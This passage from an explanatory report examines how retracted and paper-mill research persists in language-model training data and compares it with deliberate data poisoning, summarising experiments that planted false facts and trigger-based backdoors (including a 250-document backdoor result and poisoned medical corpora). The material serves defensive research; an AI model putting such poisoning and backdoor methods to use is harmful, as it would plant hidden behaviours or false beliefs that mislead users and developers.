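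*When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) counts citations received after retraction. One of Wansink's papers, about soy labels and taste, received 19 of its 94 citations after it was retracted in April 2017. Another paper, published in the *Journal of Clinical Investigation* in 2015, was about TIGIT, a protein that restrains immune cells. The journal retracted it in July 2024 for falsified data, and the paper received 60 of its 529 citations after that. The share is small because the paper had nine years to collect citations before the retraction and only about two years afterwards.

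### Patents, guidelines and policy documents

Suspect papers also spread beyond the research literature. In 2019, papers began to appear that listed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network as an affiliation for at least one author. The network was an authorship-for-sale scheme that Retraction Watch exposed in 2022, according to its article *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026). *Beyond Retractions* (2026) reports that the network's members cited one another and acknowledged a fake funder, and that only some of their papers have been retracted.

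*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) tracked nearly 2,000 of the network's papers. Patents cited 480 of them, policy documents cited 57 and clinical guidelines cited 12. Of the 278 authors it followed, more than 90 per cent kept publishing after 2022 and 23 per cent had links to a grant.

The figures are better evidence of how widely such papers spread than of harm, because a patent may cite a paper that the invention does not depend on, and a paper on which someone bought authorship may still contain real data. McIntosh argues that questionable research is as likely as other literature to shape policy. The counts alone cannot establish this, because they leave out how often policy documents cite comparable genuine papers.

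These documents matter for training data because they are often public and look authoritative. The text of a granted patent normally stays the same when a journal retracts a paper the patent cites. Twelve guidelines would add very little text to a corpus, but that text would be direct advice about treatment.

### Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors often take years to revise a page after a journal retracts one of its sources. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers on the English-language site. Editors had added 608 of them before the retraction and 237 afterwards without mentioning it in the text. The other 336 mentioned the retraction from the start.

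Of the 573 citations that Wikipedia editors added after a paper was retracted, 59 per cent mentioned the retraction, compared with the 5.4 per cent that Hsiao and Schneider found in scientific articles. Wikipedia editors may be more careful, but they may also cite many of these papers because the retraction made news.

Shi and colleagues then measured how long editors took to remove each of the 845 problematic citations or add a warning to the text. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 and added warnings to 103, leaving 278 uncorrected. The researchers excluded 83 that editors had dealt with before the retraction and estimated a median of 1,344 days, or 3.7 years, for the rest. The estimate accounts for the citations that were still uncorrected, since leaving them out would have understated how long editors took.

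The median delay was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 days in the health sciences and 2,720 days in the life sciences. Paper mills are a particular problem in the two fields with the longest delays. Editors corrected citations of open-access papers faster and citations of heavily cited papers more slowly. The papers themselves were retracted a median of 5.3 years after publication.

A program called RetractionBot adds warnings to Wikipedia's reference lists, and citations it had flagged tended to get a full correction sooner. Shi and colleagues did not count its warning as a correction, because people who read only the main text would miss it. The warning could also be missing from training data, because software that converts Wikipedia pages to plain text may drop the reference list. The claim would then remain in the corpus without its only warning.

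### How a citing passage teaches the claim

A model can learn a retracted finding from articles that cite the paper, even if a filter has removed the paper itself. Suppose a review contains the sentence "Support programmes reduce hospital visits in chronic lung disease (14)", and reference 14 is the retracted *JAMA* trial. A careful reader could look up the reference and find the retraction notice, but a model learns the claim just as it would from the trial itself. A filter that looks for the identifiers of retracted papers deletes the trial but keeps the review, because the review is not retracted.

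In Thornhill's figures, the retracted papers with at least one citation average about 21 each, which gives an idea of how much such text exists. Some citations mention only a method or list the paper among others on the same subject, without repeating the finding. But about 30 per cent of the late passages that Hsiao and Schneider found are in introductions or background sections, where authors often state earlier results briefly as established facts.

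Citing retracted papers more carefully would solve only part of this problem. About two-thirds of the dated citations in Thornhill's data appeared before the retraction or on the same day, when there was no notice to mention. Models learn the same claim from these older articles, and journals rarely go back to add a warning to them.

A paper's claims can also spread through articles that don't cite it. Hsiao and Schneider describe a case study of one retracted paper, in which researchers found 35 later articles that described its methods or results, and 161 articles that cited those 35. Of the 161, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it. A search for articles that cite the retracted paper would miss these 23. The study covers only one paper, so the proportion may not apply to others.

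### From retraction to the next model

A retraction cannot affect what users get from a model's weights until the developer releases a model trained on newer text. If the developer collects text every *c* years and takes another *r* years to release the model, and retractions fall evenly between collections, then

average wait = c/2 + r.

Assuming a new corpus is collected every year and release takes another six months, a retraction takes an average of one year to be reflected in a release. If the retraction comes the day after a collection, it takes 18 months.

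A fraudulent paper can stay in circulation long after its retraction because a new model is not always trained on new data. A developer may reuse an older corpus or add an old bulk download, such as the April 2024 copy of Hindawi's archive. A model's release date can therefore be misleading, because what matters is when somebody copied the paper. People can also keep using a downloaded model indefinitely, whatever its developer releases later.

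A model trained on data collected long after a paper's retraction may still recommend the paper. In an October 2026 article, McIntosh and Agrawal described asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended Wansink's paper as "the most directly relevant" study and did not mention the retraction. When they asked how TIGIT regulates the immune response, it recommended the retracted 2015 paper.

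An old snapshot might explain the TIGIT answer, but it is a poor explanation for the soy answer, because the journal retracted Wansink's paper more than five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Developers had plenty of time to collect the notice. There is only one answer to each question, and neither answer shows whether ChatGPT took its recommendations from its weights or from a web search.

### Estimating the unflagged papers at the snapshot date

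On any snapshot date, a corpus contains papers that journals will retract only later. A short formula estimates their share of all the papers from the past *W* years that journals eventually retract. The assumptions are that the number of such papers published each year is steady and that the time from publication to retraction follows an exponential distribution with a mean of *m* years. Under that distribution, an old paper still awaiting retraction is as likely to be retracted next month as a new one.

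Under these assumptions, the probability that a paper published *a* years before the snapshot is still unretracted is e^(−a/m). Averaging this over all ages from 0 to *W* gives

share not yet retracted = (m/W)(1 − e^(−W/m)).

If we assume that *m* = 3 years, checking a corpus against a perfect list of retractions on its snapshot date would miss 1 − e^(−1), or 63 per cent, of the papers from the last three years that journals eventually retract. For papers from the last ten years, it would miss 29 per cent.

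The next table repeats the calculation with mean delays from Oppenlaender's data.

| Source of the mean delay | m (years) | Last 3 years | Last 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | 3.0 | 63% | 29% |
| All ten publishers | 2.1 | 53% | 21% |
| Without IEEE and Hindawi | 3.1 | 64% | 30% |
| Hindawi | 1.5 | 43% | 15% |
| PLoS | 5.0 | 75% | 43% |

The assumed delay of three years is close to the average when the two publishers that retracted most heavily in bulk are excluded. But real delays do not closely follow an exponential distribution, in which the standard deviation, a measure of spread, equals the mean. Elsevier's delays have a mean of 1,100 days and a standard deviation of 1,631, because many retractions come early and a few come after decades. Most of Hindawi's delays are similar, so their standard deviation is only 320 days, against a mean of 541.

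A more general version of the formula works for delays of any shape:

share not yet retracted = average of the smaller of (delay, W) ÷ W.

Linear interpolation between Elsevier's published quartiles gives a share of about 55 per cent for the last three years, whereas the exponential formula gives 63. For Hindawi, the share could be as high as 49 per cent, compared with 43. Because a mass retraction can mark thousands of papers at once, no average describes it well.

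The assumption of steady publication is equally doubtful. Richardson and colleagues found that the number of retracted papers doubles every 3.3 years. If the yearly number of papers that journals will eventually retract grows at the same rate, more of them are recent, and the ten-year share for *m* = 3 rises from 29 to 44 per cent. The true mean delay is probably also longer than the measured one, because the slowest retractions have yet to happen. However, some of these papers already have an expression of concern on the snapshot date, so a corpus builder who also checks for those notices would miss fewer.

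The formula leaves out papers that journals will never retract. Richardson and colleagues forecast that these make up about three-quarters of suspected paper-mill papers. If publication is steady and the mean delay before retraction is three years, journals would have retracted about 18 of every 100 suspected papers from the ten years before the snapshot, and would retract about 7 more later. The other 75 would stay in the literature unretracted.

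## What makes a model absorb a false finding

Whether a model asserts a false claim from its training data depends mainly on how often the claim appears, how varied and consistent the repetitions are, how much other text contradicts it, and how plausible it is. The apparent reliability of the source seems to matter much less.

### Repetition and contradiction

Models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears in their training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found a strong relationship between frequency and recall in pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, in which a model learns from general text. But *LMEnt* (2025) tracked which facts a model learned and forgot during pretraining, and found that frequency alone could not explain the differences.

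Common facts differ from rare ones in other ways too, so a better test is to change the corpus and see what the model learns. *Rewriting History* (2025) added and removed documents about particular facts. Adding documents generally helped a model learn a fact and removing them hindered it, but neither always worked.

Contradicting text matters because of the way training penalises wrong predictions. Suppose that many passages in a corpus answer the same question and that a share *q* of them give the false answer. If the model gives that answer a probability of *p*, then

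average penalty = −q ln(p) − (1 − q) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when *p* = *q*. If nine passages in ten report that a treatment works, the model does best by giving "works" a probability of 0.9, whether or not the treatment works. For a fabricated finding that no other text disputes, *q* is 1.

Models can depart from the frequencies of claims in their training data, because they also learn patterns that connect one passage with another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether such patterns favour the truth. He trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million weights, gave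 it 59.0 per cent. When all the errors followed one false rule, the figure was 48.8 per cent, effectively no preference. Correct solutions were slightly favoured over those following a different false rule, so making errors consistent does not always remove the preference for the truth.

These are tiny models and artificial problems, but the result suggests that bad papers are most likely to mislead a model when they agree with each other. Honest mistakes by unrelated laboratories tend to differ. If a paper mill sells twenty manuscripts that all report the same effect of the same molecule, training may do little to filter out that claim.

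### Planting false facts on purpose

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts in models and tested how firmly those facts took hold. They wanted a tool for safety research, so they refined their method until it worked well. Their results therefore show what false text can do under favourable conditions.

For each false fact, the researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, on the mixture. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. The invented documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the model processed about 20 million tokens about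 a single false fact.

The 24 facts ranged from believable news to plain absurdities. The table summarises how each kind fared.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Strict test of internal signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends (5 facts) | Syria's government crushed the uprising of December 2024 | Frequent | Mostly held | Looked like true facts |
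| Earlier event (5) | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 | Frequent | Held | Three of five looked like true facts |
| Subtle technical falsehood (5) | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Frequent | Mostly held | Distinguishable from true facts |
| Egregious falsehood (9) | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less consistent | Often fragile | Distinguishable from true facts |

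The results for events after the training data ends are the least informative, because the original model already assigned a high probability to many of the false versions of those events.

The researchers tested whether the model used a fact by giving it tasks that depended on the fact but didn't ask about it. One planted falsehood was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When they asked the model to improve a trading program, it built the program around those ratios and cited 2018 research by "Dr. Elena Marconi", whom the researchers had invented. A model that has absorbed a fabricated paper could similarly apply its finding and credit its authors when answering a question that doesn't mention the paper.

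The challenges included telling the model that its recent training had contained something false, asking it to criticise a text that stated the false claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. After the warning about its training, the model still answered that the Kansas amendment, which voters had rejected, had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. Egregious falsehoods were less stable. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

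Longer reasoning did not help much either. The researchers planted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It switched from one account to the other during its reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. Evidence worked better than argument, and the models gave the false answer much less often when a simulated web search returned the correct account. But a search that returned the false account also swayed the original model, so the result shows deference to search results more than an ability to recognise the truth.

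For the internal test, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers a model computes while processing them. Probes trained on ordinary statements classified most planted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true planted facts, picked out all but the most plausible falsehoods. However, the invented documents used words of surprise unusually often, so the stricter probe may have detected traces of that style rather than evidence that the model represented the claims as false.

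The plausibility of a false fact predicted fairly well how successfully it could be planted. Before planting a fact, the researchers measured the probability the original model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. This probability explained nearly 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most tests. Most findings in retracted papers are closer in plausibility to the Roman concrete example than to a new law of gravity. A claim that a particular microRNA slows stomach cancer contradicts nothing a model has learned, and many similar claims are true.

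### Variety and consistency

A model trained on one repeated sentence can learn to recite a claim without being able to use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found that training on the same statement for eight times as long did not improve a model's ability to apply it or combine it with other facts. Training on 24 differently worded examples worked better. Slocum and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the diversity of the training documents but kept their number at 40,000. Diversity made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions but greatly improved its use of the fact in related tasks.

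The documents also had to agree with one another. Slocum and colleagues started with a poor set that contained contradictions, vague statements and leftover placeholders such as "[Name Here]", then revised one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent and direct helped a great deal, but making them look realistic hardly mattered.

A well-cited paper's finding gets some of this variety without anyone planning it, because reviews, news reports and patents repeat it. It is harder to predict how consistently citations will support the finding, since those that mention only the method or qualify the result reinforce it weakly.

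In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) measured the gap between reciting a claim and using it. They trained eight models on 1,000 statements per country that named the wrong capital. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of cases. In a game where a fixed rule picked a capital based on the models' yes-or-no answers, the rule picked the false one only 2.7 to 21.3 per cent of the time. A test that only asks for the claim can therefore overstate the claim's influence on other answers.

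They also trained a model on real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson, whereas police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, often without the inflated number. The claim appeared in 3 of 36 answers after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. A model might likewise repeat the conclusion of a retracted trial without the numbers, so searching its answers for the original figures would miss the problem.

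### Reliable sources and warning labels

Models might learn to discount unreliable sources. The best-known test of this hypothesis is *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023). A Wikipedia article helps to predict other text more than a post on the forum 4chan does, so a model might learn to absorb more from pages that look like Wikipedia.

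The researchers fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages. In the first, it learned made-up aliases for famous people from short definitions and from questions and answers about those people. Each definition began with one of two random strings. Definitions with the first string always matched the answers, and those with the second never did. In the second stage, the model received new definitions with both strings but no questions or answers. It absorbed more from those that began with the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it grew with model size. In a more direct test, the model did even better with definitions that began with a string it had never encountered. This result fits the hypothesis poorly, and the researchers could not explain it.

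Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect by rewriting their documents to name well-known people and institutions, believable fictional ones, or none at all. They found no clear difference in how well models absorbed the false facts. When they replaced technical language with everyday words, models absorbed the facts less well on some tests, but the rewriting also made the documents more generic, which may have been the real cause.

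This is evidence against the idea that a prestigious name makes a model more likely to absorb a claim, but does not refute that idea. In the experiment with aliases, the model could learn how often each string was right. Slocum and colleagues' documents all agreed, so no source had a worse record than another. The volume of 40,000 documents could also have hidden a small effect. Still, it is not safe to assume that a model has given less weight to a paper because it came from a disreputable journal. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) did find that when documents in the prompt conflict, models favour those from more credible sources. This may help with retrieval, but it is not evidence about what models absorb in training.

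Warning labels also gave little protection. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every document saying that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. In another version, they added a list of the false statements. Both reduced the effect of egregious falsehoods but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that the documents were false, but training on them still changed the models' answers. The researchers fully prevented this only when they trained on chats that explicitly instructed the model to pretend that the falsehood was true.

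A retracted paper with "RETRACTED:" in its title resembles these labelled documents. If the result carries over, a model can absorb the paper's findings even from a copy marked as retracted, so keeping the label in the training text does not replace removing the paper.

### From 40,000 documents to one paper

A single retracted paper supplies far less text than Slocum and colleagues used. If 100 articles cite an 8,000-token paper and each uses 50 tokens to describe the paper's finding, the paper and those descriptions total 13,000 tokens. The table compares this total with three experiments, assuming the same 6-trillion-token corpus as the earlier estimate.

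| Case | Text about the claim | Share of training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, main experiment | 20 million tokens | Half of the documents | Most plausible falsehoods took hold |
| Tian and Rizoiu, bushfire posts | About 4,500 tokens | 1.76% | False claim in 15 of 36 answers |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, invented facts | 26 million tokens for all the facts together | 0.012% | 25% of questions answered correctly |
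| One paper with 100 citations | 13,000 tokens | 0.0000002% | Unknown |

Slocum and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of training text and found that models typically absorbed a false fact with between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. That is roughly 80 to 400 times as much text as the paper and its citations. For plausible facts, repeating far fewer documents many times worked as well. Copies of one paper on several websites might therefore add to the effect, unless the corpus builder removes duplicates.

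The bushfire experiment used less text than the paper and its citations would supply, but that text was about eight million times more concentrated in the training data. The experiment shows that a model can absorb a false claim without seeing millions of tokens about it, but not that a few thousand are enough when mixed with trillions of others.

Fine-tuning also differs from pretraining in other ways. It comes last, so little later training can weaken its effects. It can also change a model more broadly than intended. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found that models fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about one false fact became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such training leaves a strong bias towards its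 subject, which researchers can detect even while the model processes unrelated text. Mixing in ordinary text, as Slocum and colleagues did, removes most of this bias. But fine-tuning often has to override what a model has already learned, whereas a new finding in pretraining may not contradict anything the model has learned.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) provide the closest evidence from pretraining in *Train Once, Answer All*. They trained a model with about 1.5 billion weights from scratch on 210 billion tokens and scattered test questions with their answers through the text. The model's score rose by only about one percentage point on questions that appeared four times, and by 19 points on those that appeared 144 times. By the end of training, it had forgotten most of what it learned from the questions that appeared four times.

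On this evidence, a paper with a hundred or more citations could plausibly affect a model, while one with a handful probably would not. A hundred may be too few, because Bordt and Pawelczyk tested the model on the same questions it had trained on, which is easier than recognising a finding in a hundred different wordings. But a handful may be enough for larger models, which probably need fewer repetitions. Retracted papers with at least one citation average about 21, which falls between the two. The discovery that 250 documents can plant a hidden trigger in a model doesn't resolve the question, because no other text contradicts what a trigger teaches.

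### Obscure and famous findings

False findings that are repeated more often in the training data are often contradicted more often too. If the only paper on a certain microRNA in stomach cancer is fabricated, all the training text on that question supports the false answer. But there may be so little of this text that the model cannot recall the finding. It might then output "I don't know" or a guess based on papers about similar molecules.

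Andrew Wakefield's claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism will appear many thousands of times in a training corpus, but much of that text describes the claim as false. A model is likely to learn both the claim and its refutation, and to reject the claim in most of its answers.

The greater risk probably comes from findings between these two, which many authors cite and few publicly dispute. The TIGIT paper, for example, had 469 citations before its retraction, and authors who cite such papers after retraction seldom mention the notice. A group of paper-mill articles on one narrow question can have the same effect if they support one another and no independent laboratory checks them.

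Even many corrections may not undo all the damage. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their models on true statements after the false ones, the models again named the right capital, but decisions that depended on it did not fully recover.

### Measuring the dose directly

Researchers could directly test how many repetitions a model needs to absorb a false finding by inserting invented findings into a pretraining corpus, each a known number of times. Asking existing models about retracted papers cannot establish this number, because nobody controlled how often each claim appeared in their training data. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) offers a suitable measure for the experiment, the rate of correct recall as a function of how often a fact appeared in training.

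Researchers could invent several hundred chemical compounds and toss a coin to decide whether each one raises or lowers blood pressure. The answers of a model that had learned nothing would match the planted findings about half the time. Each finding would get a mock paper of 8,000 tokens and either 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 citing passages of 50 tokens in varied wording. With 100 findings at each citation count, the total would be 8.75 million tokens, or about 0.004 per cent of the corpus that Bordt and Pawelczyk used. Their training run contained ten separate experiments that barely affected one another, so this experiment would not need its own model.

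Researchers testing how a model absorbs false findings should spread the passages that state them across the whole of pretraining. *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) instead inserted each of its unusual texts into 20 to 40 consecutive training batches, a much more concentrated exposure than a published paper gets. For some findings, the researchers should also include a retraction notice or a few failed replications, to measure how much contradiction cancels a given amount of exposure. They would then test whether the model states each finding and whether it uses it in related tasks. They would also need to repeat the experiment at several model sizes, since Bordt and Pawelczyk's largest model had only 2.7 billion weights.

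Experiments with invented compounds would show the general relationship between dose and learning, but not the effect of a particular retracted paper. To measure that effect, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with the paper and every passage repeating its finding in the training corpus, and one without them. If only the first model asserts the finding, and repeating the training gives the same result, then the paper and those passages caused the model to assert it.

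## How accidental contamination compares with deliberate poisoning

Data poisoning means deliberately adding material to training data to change what a model does. Fraudulent papers can also teach a model something false, although their authors usually had no interest in language models. This could be called "unintentional poisoning", but the name fits only if the two problems are alike in ways that affect how to deal with them.

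### Whether "unintentional poisoning" is an apt name

Researchers who study poisoning begin by describing the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can alter a fixed number of training documents and wants to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is in the model's input. The attacker also needs the model to behave normally otherwise, so that nobody notices. The table compares this attack with fraudulent science.

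| Feature | Deliberate poisoning | Fraudulent science |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | To change what a model does | To get a paper published, for a career or a fee |
| Choice of target | A particular behaviour or claim | Whatever topic suits the customer and the journal |
| Control over placement | The attacker decides where to put the text and how much of it | The author picks a journal, and other people copy the paper into corpora |
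| Concealment | From the model's developer and users | From editors, reviewers and readers |

Deliberate poisoning differs from accidental contamination only in degree when it comes to placement, since attackers rarely control what a corpus builder keeps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues argue in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that earlier research relied too heavily on established sources such as Wikipedia and ignored the effect of filtering. They show that attackers can also get text into training data through public discussion pages.

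The best argument for calling accidental contamination "poisoning" is that the publisher's motive doesn't affect training. A false paragraph changes a model's weights in the same way whether an attacker or a paper mill published it. Some researchers use "poisoning" this broadly. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues include "imperfect data curation" among the threats they study, alongside deliberate contamination. Others separate the two. *Generative AI and health misinformation*, for example, contrasts "passive reproduction of misleading content" with intentional manipulation.

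A simple test of intent is whether the author would have written the text even if no language model would ever be trained on it. Most fraudulent papers clearly would have been written anyway. The Pharmakon network's papers began to appear in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and its customers wanted publications.

"Accidental contamination" is therefore a better name for what such papers do than "unintentional poisoning", which obscures the fact that the fraud was intentional and only its effect on models was not. "Unintentional poisoning" also encourages people to borrow numbers and defences from research on attacks, some of which do not apply.

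### A backdoor from 250 documents

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs to control a certain share of a corpus or only a certain number of documents. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens of text per weight. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also varied the amount of clean text and ran each set-up three times, training 72 models in all.

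The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. By the end of training, successful attacks produced rises of over 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

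In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how often the trigger worked.

The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also chose simple behaviours, partly because these are easy to measure, and left open whether more complicated ones need more poisoned documents.

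### Medical misinformation in the Pile

The second experiment is closer to fraudulent science, because it involved planting false claims without a trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used open training corpus. They replaced some of its text with machine-written articles containing medical misinformation, trained models on the result, and had people judge whether the models' output could harm a patient.

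The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001 per cent of training tokens, in a model with 4 billion weights. That model trained on 104.7 billion tokens, so the dose was about a million tokens, or some 1,750 average-length articles. Harmful answers rose by a modest 4.8 per cent, according to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Souly and colleagues used less than half as much text and made their models produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The models and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but a false claim seems much harder to plant than a trigger.

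The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on the standard benchmarks for medical models, which include questions from licensing examinations. A broad examination will contain few questions on the poisoned topics, which makes this result less surprising. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports a similar result for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data. A good benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a model is free of a particular false finding, whether the finding entered the training data by accident or through deliberate poisoning.

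TechSpot extended Alber and colleagues' 0.001 per cent result to misinformation that is already online and enters training data by accident. Retracted papers make up a similar share of a corpus, 0.0006 to 0.0027 per cent on the earlier assumptions, but the comparison is misleading. Alber and colleagues concentrated their text on selected medical topics and made all of it wrong, whereas retracted papers are spread across thousands of unrelated questions and some of their findings are true. The experiment is a better guide to a narrow subject in which a paper mill has produced much of the literature.

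#### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also built a check that screens a model's answers instead of its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "this drug may treat that disease". A language model breaks an answer into statements of that form. Software then looks for the closest match to each statement in the graph and treats the statement as false if the graph does not contain it. The check caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful passages.

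The check's false alarms are a serious weakness. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 80.3 per cent of the passages the check flagged were harmful, and it classified 78.1 per cent of all passages correctly. Together, these figures imply that about 71 per cent of the test passages were harmful, and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 5 per cent of a model's answers were harmful, the same error rates would mean that more than nine in ten flags were false alarms.

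An algorithm compiled the graph from PubMed abstracts and PubMed Central full texts, which include papers that journals later retracted. If a fraudulent paper supplied one of the graph's 416,302 relationships, an answer that repeated the paper's claim would pass the check. The check would also flag a sound finding too new to be in the graph.

The researchers also tried simpler remedies. They prompted the poisoned model to follow the best medical evidence, supplied it with relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced harmful answers. Unlike commercial chatbots, these models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a chatbot.

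### Why 250 documents is not a threshold for false findings

A trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned documents, so in training it is always followed by gibberish, however much clean text the corpus contains. With a false finding, the corpus usually also includes other papers on the same question, which can counter its influence.

Suppose a model only matches the frequencies in its training text. The probability that it gives a false answer is then *q*, the share of passages on the question that support that answer. Every passage containing the trigger supports the false answer, so *q* is 1 however large the corpus. For a false finding that 250 passages support and 250 contradict, *q* is 0.5. If 4,750 passages contradict it instead, *q* is 0.05.

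Even a trillion tokens on unrelated subjects don't contradict a fabricated result about a microRNA, and if nobody has disputed that result, *q* is 1 for it too. So a model may learn an obscure finding even if the paper reporting it is a tiny share of the corpus, as Souly and colleagues found with poisoned documents. Their figure of 250 documents doesn't apply here, because recalling a particular finding is a different task from producing gibberish.

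The number of documents needed also varies among backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more complex backdoor in models trained to carry out tasks with tools (agents). When poisoned text made up 0.1 per cent of the corpus, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20 per cent of prompts by the end of training. At 0.01 and 0.0005 per cent, it did so on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts. Even 0.0005 per cent is about three times the share of poisoned text that was enough to backdoor Souly and colleagues' largest model. The researchers ran each set-up only once, so the exact success rates are uncertain.

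Clean data can affect a backdoor in different ways. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) cites work in which clean data made no difference, and other work in which a backdoor failed when poisoned examples made up less than about 5 per cent of the data in one type of fine-tuning. In its own experiments, some poisoned examples had little or no effect alone but taught the model a trait tied to a trigger once the researchers added clean examples. The clean examples apparently showed the model when not to display the trait. Sound papers on the same question would not normally help a model learn a false finding in this way, because the finding has no trigger to set it apart.

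Further training on clean text may not remove a false claim either. It slowly weakened one of the backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues, which made a model switch from English to German. But when Tian and Rizoiu took models that had learned false capitals and trained them further on text that did not mention the countries concerned, the models gave the false capital more often, on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121. Training on the true capitals did correct the direct answers. A developer who hopes newer data will displace a retracted finding therefore needs text that addresses that finding.

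### What makes fraudulent papers harder to handle

The documents an attacker plants to poison training data often share a feature such as an account, a website or a trigger, so finding one makes the others easier to find. Fraudulent papers come from many paper mills and thousands of customers who do not know each other. Experts have linked some of these papers through shared images and wording, but removing one mill's papers leaves the other mills' papers in place.

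Fraudulent papers also appear in the sources that corpus builders trust most. For their simulated attack, Alber and colleagues divided the Pile's sources into "vulnerable" ones, such as web crawls and discussion sites, and "stable" ones, where people check what goes in. They counted PubMed's abstracts and PubMed Central as stable because of peer review. That is reasonable for an attacker who posts text on websites, but paper mills produce papers specifically to pass peer review. A developer who guarded against poisoning by relying more on "stable" sources would probably take in more fraudulent papers.

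An attacker who wanted varied, independent-looking support for a false claim would have to write that support. A published paper that makes a false claim can gain it from researchers who cite the paper in good faith, and nothing about their articles would cause a filter to flag them.

Finally, accidental contamination has no planted signature to search for. Someone who learns the trigger in Souly and colleagues' documents can find all 250 with a text search. A false finding can be worded in many ways, and its most distinctive detail may not be the part that misleads. Tian and Rizoiu showed this by separating two errors in the Australian bushfire posts, the inflated count of 183 and the phrase "arrests for arson". When they trained models on passages that combined the correct count of 24 with the false phrase, 58.3 per cent of the answers asserted arson arrests. Passages with the wrong count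 but the correct legal wording produced no such answers. A filter that searched for "183" would have removed these passages and kept the ones that led models to assert arson arrests. An odd phrase such as "vegetative electron microscopy" is easy to find, but most fraudulent papers contain nothing like it.

Accidental contamination is in some ways easier to deal with than deliberate poisoning. Paper mills adapt to journals' checks and have little reason to study an AI developer's filters. They also don't choose their claims to do as much harm as possible. Journals eventually mark some of the papers as retracted, but nobody does this for an attacker's web pages.

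### Bixonimania

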